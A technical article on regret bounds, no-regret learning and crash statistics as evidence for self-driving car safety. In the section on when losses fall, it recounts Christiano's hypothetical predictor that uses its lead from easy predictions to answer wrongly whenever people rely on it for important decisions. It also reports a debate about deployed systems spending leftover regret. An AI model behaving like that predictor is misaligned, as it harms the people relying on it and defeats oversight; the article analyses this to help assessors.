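If the best policy has one fatal crash in 100 million miles, as human drivers do, the small-loss bound allows the learner about 11 more. The bound reaches 18,600 only when L* is T/4, meaning the best policy has a fatal crash every four miles on average.

Eleven excess crashes are too many for 100 million miles, but the excess soon becomes small relative to the distance driven. If the best policy keeps crashing at the human rate, it will have had 26 fatal crashes after about 2.6 billion miles. The bound then allows the learner 26 more crashes than the best policy, which meets the target of one excess crash per 100 million miles. All US traffic covers that distance in about seven hours, but would take 10,400 years to cover the distance required by the worst-case bound.

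The assessor has to check two conditions before relying on this result. The first is that the car runs Hedge with the small-loss learning rate, because the worst-case rate does not give the small-loss bound. The worst-case rate for 100 million rounds is η ≈ 0.0007, so a fatal crash lowers a policy's weight by less than a tenth of one percent. If one policy is perfectly safe and the other 999 all crash on the same dangerous miles, the learner has about 9,300 fatal crashes before it settles on the safe one. With η ≈ 1.55, the small-loss rate for L* = 1, it has about five. Spacing the dangerous miles further apart does not change either number, as long as enough of them occur, because Hedge changes its weights only when some policy loses.

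The small-loss setting depends on L*, which nobody knows in advance. An upper limit on L* is enough, because the bound calculated for that limit still holds if the true value is smaller. Guessing too low weakens the guarantee but does not remove it. If the best policy has 100 fatal crashes, a learner set up for L* = 1 may have up to 206 in total, compared with up to 144 under the right setting.

The second condition is that L* is small. The theorem holds for every value of L*, so to use the row with 11 crashes, an assessor must show that some policy on the list would have about one fatal crash in 100 million miles. Showing that crashes are this rare takes a lot of test driving. Ordinary losses also count towards L*. If the best policy averages half a unit of discomfort a mile and a crash counts as 10⁷ units, the discomfort over 100 million miles equals five crashes. L* is then 6 instead of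 1, and the permitted excess rises from about 11 to 16.

A guarantee of this kind also exists for learners that don't randomise. Wu and colleagues analyse a weighted vote in which each policy backs one of two options, such as braking or driving on, and the car follows the side with more weight. Each time a policy errs, its weight shrinks by a fixed fraction. If that fraction is one half and the best of 1,000 policies makes one fatal error, their theorem limits the car to 30 fatal errors in total. Some assessors may prefer this limit because it holds on every run, whereas Hedge's is an average. The drawback is a factor of 2 on the best policy's own errors, which no deterministic learner can avoid in the worst case. If the best policy has 10,000 crashes, the car could have more than 20,000.

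### The crashes needed to find the safe policy

Suppose some policy on the list never crashes. Then L* is 0, but the small-loss bound still permits ln N, or about seven, fatal crashes. It seems that a clever enough learner should be able to avoid them, since the list includes a perfect driver from the first mile.

Wu and colleagues show how badly a car can do if it follows any policy with a clean record and replaces it only after a crash. Suppose 999 of the policies each fail to recognise a different hazard, and the last policy recognises them all. If each hazard appears while the car is following the policy that misses it, the car has 999 fatal crashes before it reaches the safe policy. Each time, the other 999 policies would have braked.

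The halving algorithm uses this information by taking a majority vote among the policies with clean records. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the voters were wrong, and the algorithm removes them. A list of 1,000 can shrink by half at most nine times before a single policy remains, so the car has at most nine fatal crashes. Jamieson proves that with N policies, the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, rounded down, however long the car drives. In the 999-hazard example, the vote is right until only two policies with clean records remain. Those two disagree about the last hazard, so the car has at most one fatal crash.

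But for some lists of policies, the halving algorithm can't guarantee fewer than nine crashes. Suppose that on each dangerous mile, half of the remaining policies brake and half drive on. The car is deterministic, so an adversary can predict its choice and make that choice fatal. The policies that chose the other action still have made no mistakes, so the adversary can do this nine times.

A car that chooses at random can halve this number but can't eliminate it. Take a list of 1,024 policies, which splits evenly ten times:

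1. On the first dangerous mile, 512 policies brake and 512 drive on. The environment flips a fair coin to decide which choice is fatal.
2. Nothing in the car's past experience helps it to predict the coin, so it crashes with probability 1/2 whatever it does.
3. The 512 policies that chose correctly keep their clean records. On the next dangerous mile they split 256 to 256, and the environment flips the coin again.
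4. After ten dangerous miles, exactly one policy has a clean record. The car has had five fatal crashes on average.

Five is an average over the coin flips, so for every learner there is at least one sequence of dangers on which its expected number of crashes is five or more, even though one policy never crashes. For a list of N policies, the lower bound is about ½ log₂ N. A list of 1,000 doesn't split evenly every time, so the exact figure is 4.98.

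The floor exists because the learner has to find out which policy is safe. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no answers. The car gets an answer only on a dangerous mile, and it has to act before getting it, so each answer carries an even chance of a crash. Uneventful miles don't help because every policy handles them without a crash, so they don't rule any out.

The floor is higher in the earlier game, where the learner had about 6.5 crashes with 1,000 policies, because the policies could fail one at a time and the learner had to follow a single policy instead of relying on a majority. That floor is only slightly below the small-loss bound of 6.9, so no algorithm could do much better in that setting.

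The floor of five also assumes that the learner sees how every policy would have fared. Suppose instead that the car sees only the result of the action it takes, and that only one of its 1,000 actions is safe. It then has to try them one by one. The safe action is equally likely to come at any point in that order, so the car has about 500 fatal crashes on average before finding it.

Whether a list is as bad as the evenly splitting one depends on how its policies disagree. If 1,000 policies differ only in how they park, they all do the same thing on a dangerous mile and the floor doesn't apply. But a simple infinite list can be worse than any finite one. Suppose each policy brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than a different distance, and one of these distances is always right. An adversary can place the obstacle in the middle of the range still in doubt, make the car's choice the wrong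 one, and repeat this with the half that remains. The range never shrinks to a single distance, so a deterministic car can err on every dangerous mile. Storing the distance in 32 bits makes the list finite, and a car that uses the halving algorithm then crashes at most 32 times.

Evidence gathered before deployment lowers these numbers. If testing cuts the 1,000 policies to ten, including the safe one, the lower bound for an evenly splitting list falls from about five crashes to less than two. The bound is half a crash with two policies left and reaches zero only when one remains.

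Engineers can also keep the whole list but start with unequal weights. If one policy is perfectly safe and the learner drops each policy at its first crash, the small-loss proof limits the expected number of crashes to ln(1/w), where w is the safe policy's share of the starting weight. With equal shares, the limit is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If engineers give 90% of the weight to one thoroughly tested policy and it is safe, the limit falls to about 0.1. If the safe policy is instead one of the other 999, which share the remaining 10% equally, the limit rises to about 9.2.

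## Checking what the guarantee does not cover

A system can meet the guarantee from the small-loss bound in full and still be unsafe. The bound's figure, about eleven more fatal crashes than the best policy over 100 million miles, is an expected total. It applies to a car that keeps learning throughout, and it compares the car with a list of policies in the traffic that the car itself encountered.

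### When the losses fall

A regret bound limits the total excess loss, not when it occurs. Eleven excess crashes spread over a year count the same as eleven on the first icy morning. Good results in one kind of decision can also offset bad results in another. In 2015 Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, built a troubling example based on this offsetting.

His example is a predictor whose total loss is no higher than that of any strategy a human could carry out. We know nothing else about it, so we have to allow for the worst behaviour that fits the guarantee. Suppose the predictor can foresee some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each time it gets the detail right, its loss falls further below the human's. It could then give a completely wrong answer whenever somebody relies on it for an important decision, as long as the extra loss is no greater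 than the lead it has built up.

A car might make 10,000 predictions, each with loss 0 if right and 1 if wrong. In 9,900 of them, it predicts whether the next traffic light will be red. It can work this out from the timing of the lights, but a person can only guess. In the other 100, it predicts whether a pedestrian will step into the road, and a person gets all of these right. The person gets about half the lights wrong, for a total loss of about 4,950. The car gets every light right and every pedestrian wrong, for a total loss of 100, so its regret against the person is about −4,850.

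A larger loss for pedestrians would keep 4,950 points from outweighing even one error, but it wouldn't reduce the number of errors that Hedge's bound allows. For 1,000 policies and 10,000 rounds, the bound allows 186 errors, so it doesn't rule out an error on every one of the 100 pedestrians.

Christiano's own remedy was to compare the predictor with a class containing every simple modification of it. One member of this class is a person who may consult the predictor. In the example, she would trust the car about the lights, rely on her own eyes for the pedestrians, and lose nothing. The car's regret against her is 100, and the points it earned do not offset any of it.

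Christiano found this approach unsatisfying, and it also still allows the usual regret. If the guarantee against the new class were as tight as Hedge's bound for two experts, it would still permit 59 errors in 10,000 rounds, and all of them could involve pedestrians. Christiano later narrowed the aim to low-stakes settings, where no single decision matters much.

An engineer can also run a separate copy of Hedge on the important rounds. With 1,000 policies and 100 pedestrian rounds, its regret bound is about 19 errors, and success with traffic lights can't offset any of them. But the car then has to recognise an important round before it acts, and if it misses a pedestrian, it will probably also miss that the round is important.

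### Regret left over from training

Good performance during training can also offset losses after deployment. Christiano discussed this online a few years later with a critic of his plan for using AI systems to check other AI systems. He had warned that a regret bound covers an average over a long sequence, so a system that trains for a while and is then deployed could do arbitrarily badly until it gets corrective data. After a catastrophe, that data generally comes too late.

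The critic replied that the bound limits total regret to something like √T. If the developers use up all the permitted regret in training, the bound allows only about 1/√T more regret per round after deployment, however much the data change.

Christiano agreed with the mathematics but thought the plan extremely infeasible, because the developers would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make. The critic then used the same bound to argue that if training ends with total regret 1,000 below the limit, the model can get the next 1,000 questions wrong without breaking the guarantee. Christiano accepted this too, but answered that one could run the task 1,001 times, which would still be a tiny part of the training. A good average was enough for him because the task he had in mind was testing another model, where one failed test does little harm.

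The critic's last worry was that the system might incur the rest of its allowed regret after deployment and need more human feedback to recover. People might be far too slow to provide that feedback to AI systems that think much faster than they do. Developers would then have to fall behind their competitors or continue with too little feedback. Christiano said that any machine-learning system can have this problem, although one that nobody is trying to align can get its new training data from the world rather than from people. He was fairly optimistic that people could eventually be asked only small questions, or none.

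His answer about repetition works for questions you can ask again, but a car can't repeat a merge. The debt can also be large, even with plain Hedge. Suppose a car uses Hedge to choose between two policies, A and B, with its learning rate set for the worst case over 100 million rounds. In the simulator, A never crashes, while B crashes 10,000 times because the simulated brakes are faulty. On the road, B never crashes, but A crashes at a certain kind of junction.

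The car starts on the road with 91% of its weight on A, and each crash shifts the weights only slightly. By the time A would have crashed 10,000 times on the road, the car has crashed about 7,400 times on average, while B would have avoided every death. Over simulator and road together, both policies have 10,000 crashes, and so does the learner, to within one crash, so its regret is practically zero.

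If the engineers had reset the weights at deployment and dropped each policy after its first crash, the expected number of road crashes would have been one half, but they would also have lost all the correct information from the simulator. An assessor should ask for a bound that starts counting at deployment, with the weights the car has then.

### When the system stops learning

Many manufacturers train a policy, freeze it and copy it to every car. A regret bound describes a learner while it learns, so applying the bound to the frozen policy requires an online-to-batch conversion.

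We assume every training mile is an independent draw from one fixed distribution of miles. A policy's true loss is its average loss over that distribution, and ℓ* is the lowest true loss of any policy on the list.

1. The learner decides how to choose on mile t using only the earlier miles. Mile t is independent of those, so the learner's expected loss on it equals the true loss of the learner's current version.
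2. Adding up the miles, the learner's expected total loss is the sum of the true losses of its T successive versions.
3. The policy with the lowest true loss has an expected total of Tℓ*. The best policy in hindsight has at most this much on average.
4. If R is the regret bound, the T true losses therefore add up to at most Tℓ* + R, and their average is at most ℓ* + R/T.
5. The engineers pick one of the T versions at random, each with equal probability, and freeze it. Its expected true loss is exactly that average.

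For Hedge this gives

expected loss per mile of the frozen version ≤ ℓ* + B√(ln N / 2T).

The bound still contains the factor B. With 1,000 policies and 100 million training miles, the last term allows one excess fatal crash every 5,400 miles. The small-loss bound allows about 11 over the same distance if the best policy matches human drivers.

But a frozen policy doesn't improve, so the number of excess crashes the guarantee allows grows in proportion to the distance it drives. After 2.6 billion miles, that number is about 276, compared with 26 for a learner that never stopped updating.

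Step 5 is easy to overlook. The proof covers a version drawn at random from all those produced during training, but manufacturers normally deploy the last one. Engineers could instead deploy the average of all the versions if the losses were convex, but driving losses aren't.

Step 1 fails if the miles come from a different distribution after deployment. Suppose all training happens in summer, when two policies drive equally safely and one is a little smoother. The learner picks the smoother policy, which slides off every icy bend in winter. The learner's regret in training was small, but its loss in winter is as high as B allows. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the same danger for AI models in general. A model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely when the inputs shift or an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt.

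Step 1 also fails if the miles have the right distribution but aren't independent. Suppose the engineers record 1,000 typical miles and replay each of them 100,000 times. The learner has still seen only 1,000 independent miles, so T in the formula should be 1,000, not 100 million. This raises the permitted excess from one crash in 5,400 miles to one in 17.

### Average regret and the tail

Nearly all the bounds so far limit expected regret. They can't distinguish a car that has ten excess crashes on every run from one that has none on 999 runs out of 1,000 and 10,000 on the remaining run, because both average ten excess crashes per run.

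This matters most for algorithms tuned to minimize expected regret. In a bandit problem where each action has a fixed but unknown average loss, a popular algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) keeps an optimistic estimate for every action, set below the average loss it has observed by a margin that shrinks as it tries the action more. In each round it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The best algorithms of this kind have expected regret that grows only like log T, much more slowly than √T.

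Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that such algorithms pay for this with a heavy tail. For essentially all continuous loss distributions,

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for large x, up to a constant fraction of T. The approximation fixes the power of x and ignores constants. A tail of 1/x fits with a small average because each tenfold range of regret adds the same amount, ln 10 or about 2.3, to the expectation. Regrets between 100,000 and a million therefore contribute as much as those between 10 and 100.

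Over a million rounds, the learner has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of taking a bad action most of the time. If each of a million cars learns separately, about one of them will do this. If they all share one learner, there is about a one-in-a-million chance that the whole fleet will.

Fan and Glynn show that the most likely cause is bad luck at the start. The best action gives poor results the first few times, so the algorithm rates it too low and seldom tries it again. A car that meets ice on its first three trips along the safest road may avoid that road for years. The algorithm is also sensitive to wrong assumptions about the noise. If the best action's results vary more than the designer assumed, or if bad days come in runs, as icy ones do, even the expected regret can grow almost in proportion to T.

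Multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b makes the tail lighter, at about x^−(1+b). With b = 1, the one-in-a-million chance becomes one in a trillion. But expected regret goes up, and in a car the algorithm more often tries manoeuvres that it currently estimates to be worse.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, showed that no algorithm with logarithmic expected regret on every fixed problem can have a light tail. They call a tail light if the chance of regret proportional to T falls exponentially in some power of T. A light tail is possible if the designer accepts expected regret of about √T. Their algorithm explores more than the standard ones early on and less towards the end, and its chance of regret proportional to T is at most about e^(−c√T) for some constant c. Their follow-up, *Regret Distribution in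 Stochastic Bandits* (2023), adds that knowing T in advance can help lighten the tail.

The chance depends heavily on c. Over a million rounds, c = 1 makes it far too small for an assessor to worry about, but c = 0.01 makes it one in 22,000, which is worse than the heavy-tailed algorithm's one in a million. An assessor therefore needs to know the constants as well as the rate.

A light tail for regret also depends on a light tail for the losses. Simchi-Levi and colleagues assume that, for some number σ, the probability of a loss exceeding its average by more than x is at most e^(−x²/2σ²), and that the same bound holds for losses below the average. If a fatal crash is a loss of 10 million units and has probability 10⁻⁸ per mile, σ must be at least 1.6 million, so the guarantee still depends on the loss range through σ.

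Hedge with full information has a milder tail. The car chooses at random, so its actual loss in each round differs from its expected loss. Hoeffding's lemma also implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, these differences raise the total loss by no more than B√(T ln(1/δ) / 2). Over 100 million rounds with 1,000 policies, the limit on excess crashes is 18,600 on average, about 33,800 with 99% probability, and about 44,900 with 99.9999% probability.

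High-probability bounds also exist for bandits, but the usual ones for UCB require the designer to choose the allowed failure probability, δ, before the algorithm runs. A manufacturer that chose δ = 0.01 can't later turn its 99% guarantee into one that fails with probability at most one in a million. EXP3-IX, a variant of EXP3, avoids this problem because one setting works for every δ.

### Mistakes with no way back

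So far we have assumed that the learner can carry on after a mistake. Suppose a car starts at an unmarked fork. One branch is a good road, where every later round has loss 0. The other ends in a ditch that the car can never leave, where every round has loss 1. The environment flips a coin to decide which branch is which.

The car has no information about the coin before it chooses a branch, so it ends up in the ditch with probability 1/2, and its expected loss over T rounds is T/2. A policy that takes the safe branch has zero loss. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of T/2 against that policy, or 1/2 per round, however large T is.

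The result is very different for ordinary regret. As with an unavoidable collision, rounds in which every action has the same loss add nothing to regret, so only the first round can add to it. The car's regret is at most 1 after a million rounds in the ditch, and a bound proportional to √T still holds.

Policy regret is the measure that takes the ditch into account. Write the loss in round t as f_t(a₁, …, a_t), because it may depend on every action up to then. For a comparator that repeats one action a, the two measures are

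ordinary regret = Σ f_t(a₁, …, a_t) − min over a of Σ f_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, a)

policy regret = Σ f_t(a₁, …, a_t) − min over a of Σ f_t(a, …, a).

In the first formula, the comparator inherits the learner's history and changes only the current action. In the second, it acts from the beginning and faces the world its own actions would have produced. *Competing Against Adaptive Agents by Minimizing Counterfactual Notions of Regret* (Marinov, 2021) gives self-driving cars as a case where this difference matters, because other traffic reacts to the car.

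The difference can be large even when everything is reversible. Suppose other drivers leave gaps for a car that waited its turn at the last merge, but close them if it squeezed in.

| What the car did at the last merge | Loss if it waits now | Loss if it squeezes in now |
|---|---|---|
| Waited | 0.1 | 0 |
| Squeezed in | 1 | 0.5 |

Squeezing in has the lower loss in both rows, so Hedge soon chooses it nearly every time and loses almost 5,000 over 10,000 merges. Always waiting would have lost about 1,000, so the policy regret is almost 4,000. The ordinary regret is at most about 29, and an assessor who looked only at that figure would conclude that the car had learned to merge well.

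Bounds on policy regret exist, but they are weaker. Marinov finds that policy regret can't grow more slowly than T^(2/3) under bandit feedback, a limit that doesn't apply when the learner observes the losses of all the actions at once. For 100 million rounds, T^(2/3) is about 215,000, while √T is 10,000. The results are more encouraging in games where both players use natural no-regret algorithms, since each player's policy regret then also grows more slowly than T.

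A regret bound that grows more slowly than T cannot cover the fork, where the first action fixes every later loss and the regret is T/2. Such a bound has to assume that the effect of each action on later losses eventually fades.

In reinforcement learning, where actions change the learner's situation, this assumption often appears as a number called the diameter, D. For each pair of situations, the fastest policy for getting from one to the other needs some average number of rounds, and D is the largest of these averages. If a mistake puts the car in the worst possible situation, getting back takes about D rounds on average, with a loss of up to B in each, so a single mistake can add about B × D to the total loss.

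For losses between 0 and 1, a typical bound is on the order of DS√(AT), where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and T the number of rounds. Suppose a tow truck can pull the car out of the ditch but takes 1,000 rounds to arrive, so D is 1,000. With ten situations, five actions and 100 million rounds, the bound is about 220 million, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 100 million. If no truck ever comes, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing for any T.

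An accurate model of driving has an infinite diameter, because no policy can get from a state where a pedestrian is dead back to one where that pedestrian is alive. Engineers usually avoid this by dividing driving into episodes and restarting after each crash. That is accurate for a simulator, but on the road it means counting the death as one large loss after which traffic resumes, which brings back the problem of choosing B. An assessor should check which of these treatments a proof relies on. The argument at the fork also assumes that nobody can tell the car which branch is safe, and a mentor who knows the road would remove that difficulty.

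### What the comparator would have done

In the exchange about unspent regret, Christiano agreed with his critic that a regret bound needs a separate argument that some strategy in the class performs well. For a car, that argument is about L*, the best policy's own fatal crashes:

the car's expected fatal crashes ≤ L* + permitted excess.

A manufacturer may report only the regret. Suppose the best of its policies has 200 fatal crashes in 100 million miles and the learner has 190. The regret is −10, which is better than any theorem guarantees, but the car's fatal crash rate is about 190 times that of a human driver.

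A manufacturer can lower the regret without making the car safer by removing the best policy from the list. Suppose a car has 12 fatal crashes, the best policy has 1 and the second best has 20. The regret is 11. If the manufacturer deletes the best policy and the car drives exactly as before, the regret falls to −8. The assessor should therefore ask for both the car's total and the comparator's total, and check which policies the manufacturer left out.

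A low value of L* can also be luck. Suppose each of the 1,000 policies would average five fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate. If crashes occur independently, each policy has a probability of e^−5, or about 0.7%, of driving that distance without a fatal crash, so about seven of the 1,000 would have none. The best policy in hindsight then has L* = 0, and the regret bound for those miles may correctly use that value, but the same policy should have about five fatal crashes over the next 100 million miles.

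## Estimating how much driving would show that failures are rare

We can reverse the calculation that gave an unsafe policy a 0.7% chance of a clean record, and use a clean driving record to set an upper limit on the crash rate itself. No regret bound provides such a limit. This method also takes far less driving than the 3.5 × 10¹⁶ miles that the worst-case regret bound requires.

### The rule of three

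Suppose a car has the same probability p of a fatal crash on every mile, and what happens on one mile doesn't affect the others.

1. The probability of n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is very close to e^(−pn).
2. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that gave the record less than a 5% chance.
3. The borderline value satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives pn = 2.996, so p is about 3/n.

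After n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on the fatal crash rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 million such miles, the limit is three fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about three times the human rate. Lowering the limit to the human rate takes 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

The 95% confidence means that a car whose true rate is above 3/n has less than a one-in-twenty chance of finishing the test without a fatal crash. The probability that this particular car's rate is below the limit is a different quantity, which depends on what the assessor believed before the test. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. If the car has one fatal crash during the test, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is 6.3/n.

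The rule also requires the manufacturer to choose the policy before the test, since the best of 1,000 records may be clean by luck. If the manufacturer chooses afterwards, the assessor must divide the 5% by 1,000. This raises the limit to 9.9/n, so it takes 990 million clean miles to bring the limit down to the human rate.

### RAND's calculation in 2016

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the report, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

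That figure assumes that no failures occur during the test, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive if some did.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20%, if it matches the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
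| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The second row is so large because the relative error of a count shrinks only with the square root of the count, so reducing it to 20% takes about 96 deaths (1.96/√96 = 0.2). The third row is large because a 20% improvement is hard to tell from none. A larger improvement takes less driving to show. Suppose humans have one fatal crash per 100 million miles and the car has a fifth as many. If the car has at most two fatal crashes in 630 million miles, that shows at 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the human rate, and it has an 87% chance of meeting that limit.

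Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed, though they acknowledged that it is neither. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because cars improved. NHTSA estimates that it then rose to nearly 1.4 in 2021 and fell to 1.10 in 2025.

### Where driverless fleets stand in 2026

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is just under RAND's 275 million, though the cars ran many versions of the software over those miles. Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages.

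| Severity of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |

Three crashes is a small count, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so even the upper end is 85% below the benchmark of 58, if we treat the benchmark as exact. The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where humans would have had 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, where humans would have had 169. The company counts every crash, regardless of who caused it.

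Waymo produced these results itself, but other people can check much of the evidence. The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires of every operator, and the human figures come from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven. Waymo restricts the human figures to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Location matters a great deal because the human benchmark for serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

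The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100. A driverless fleet records only its own miles, so the fair comparison is with the rate of crashed vehicles. Using the rate of crashes would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

The benchmark also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries are not corrected for underreporting. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars, so they describe the traffic that Waymo replaces but are easier to beat than figures for sober drivers in new cars would be.

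Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) splits the crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports their main result as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. Over 25 million miles, it found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models.

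Outside academics have found a more mixed pattern. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most matched situations. The exceptions, according to *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving*, were driving at dawn or dusk and turning. The study can't provide a crash rate because its data covered crashes, not miles driven, but an assessor can use it to decide where to look for weaknesses that an overall average might hide.

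### What the totals show about fatal crashes

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. It counts them in the serious category, which contains three crashes, so between zero and three were fatal. If none was fatal, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If all three were, the limit is about 2.9. The national figure for human drivers is about one, or somewhat more when counted per crashed vehicle. Even if none of the three was fatal, the mileage alone shows only that the fleet is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers.

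A few cases may also be missing. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes may well also have 95% fewer fatal ones, since both mostly involve high speeds or people on foot. But this assumes that the software has no rare fault that usually kills. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations show how the software handles situations in which people have died, but not whether it creates new deadly situations.

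### When past miles stop counting

The rule of three applies to a fixed system in fixed conditions. Jones (2025), writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a mailing list for safety engineers, quoted the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who pointed out that RAND's inference assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". But Strigini agreed with RAND that it takes a long time to establish an acceptable level of safety from mileage alone.

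Software updates change the system, but Waymo pools miles from different releases because smaller groups of miles would give weaker statistics. Suppose the newest release has driven 20 million miles without a fatal crash. By itself, this record gives an upper limit of 15 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A release ten times as dangerous as a human driver would still have a 14% chance of the same record, and 250 million good miles from older releases don't reduce that chance.

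A car that runs Hedge may change its choice of policy after any round. If it completes a test without a crash, we can still say with 95% confidence that its crash probabilities for each mile of the test added up to no more than about 3. This bound covers only the miles already driven, and the next mile may have a different crash probability because Hedge has changed its weights. The policies on the list stay fixed, so testing one of them can supply the estimate of L* that the small-loss bound needs.

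New places cause a similar problem. Waymo's current cities have no appreciable snowfall, and the published comparison covers surface streets only. Suppose a fleet has 0.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on dry roads and 40 on snow. In a region where 5% of its miles are snowy, its overall rate would be about 2.2, twice the human rate. Its earlier record contains no snowy miles, so it provides no upper bound on the rate in snow.

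The cars in a fleet also share software, maps and suppliers, so they may fail together. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day, and each day has a one-in-1,000 chance that a faulty map update reaches every car and causes 100 fatal crashes. The fleet averages ten fatal crashes per 100 million miles, but it has a 74% chance of driving for 300 days without any. An assessor who applies the rule of three to those 300 million miles gets an upper limit of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a tenth of the true rate.

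Days are a better unit for independent trials than miles, because cars that share software can all make the same mistake on the same day. After 300 days without a disaster, the rule of three puts the chance of a disastrous day at no more than 1%, with 95% confidence, which is not reassuring. Human drivers have this problem to a lesser degree, because a million of them rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

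### Making a rare failure common

Simulation lets engineers test each release over many more miles, including miles in snow. They want to estimate how likely a failure is in ordinary traffic. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines this probability as the chance that a measure of safety falls below a threshold when traffic conditions follow a given distribution. The paper argues that proving a car always acts correctly is infeasible, partly because correctness is hard to define. For example, a car may have to run a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry behind it.

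Ordinary simulation is still slow, because a crash with probability 10⁻⁸ per mile is as rare in an accurate simulator as on the road. Importance sampling solves this by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real driving, then reweighting the results to correct for the difference.

Suppose a fatal crash happens exactly when three things occur on the same mile: a pedestrian steps out from behind a van (one mile in 1,000), low sun dazzles the camera (one mile in 1,000), and the road is too slippery for the car to stop in time (one mile in 100). If the three are independent, the probability of a fatal crash is 10⁻⁸ per mile.

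1. The engineers simulate each mile with a different distribution, called the proposal distribution, in which each of the three conditions has probability 1/2. All three now coincide on one mile in eight.
2. They give each crash a weight, equal to its probability in real traffic divided by its probability under the proposal. This likelihood ratio is (0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 8 × 10⁻⁸.
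3. In 1,000 simulated miles they see about 125 crashes. The weights add up to 125 × 8 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁵.
4. Dividing by 1,000 miles gives 10⁻⁸, the correct answer.

The correction works for any proposal that can produce every kind of crash. If a simulated mile x has probability P(x) in real traffic and Q(x) under the proposal, then the crash probability is the average, over miles drawn from Q, of P(x)/Q(x) when x ends in a crash and 0 when it doesn't. Dividing by Q(x) cancels the frequency with which the simulator produces x.

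The estimate from 1,000 miles has a standard error of about 8%. Ordinary simulation would need about 14 billion miles for the same precision, about 14 million times as many as importance sampling. For comparison, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) puts Waymo's total simulated mileage up to then at 15 billion.

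### The curse of rarity

Real traffic has far more than three variables, and changing the probabilities of too many of them can make the method need more miles than ordinary simulation. Suppose the simulator also contains 40 distant cars that don't affect the crash, each with a 10% chance of changing lane. If the engineers raise all these chances to 50% as well, the weights become very uneven. Each distant car multiplies the average squared weight by 0.1²/0.5 + 0.9²/0.5 = 1.64, so all 40 together multiply it by about 390 million. The test then needs about 30 times as many miles as ordinary simulation.

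In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) see this as part of a wider problem. Dangerous events are so rare, and the driving environment has so many variables, that most driving data contain almost no information about those events. Importance sampling works poorly with that many variables. Deep learning handles them well but has difficulty learning from such rare events.

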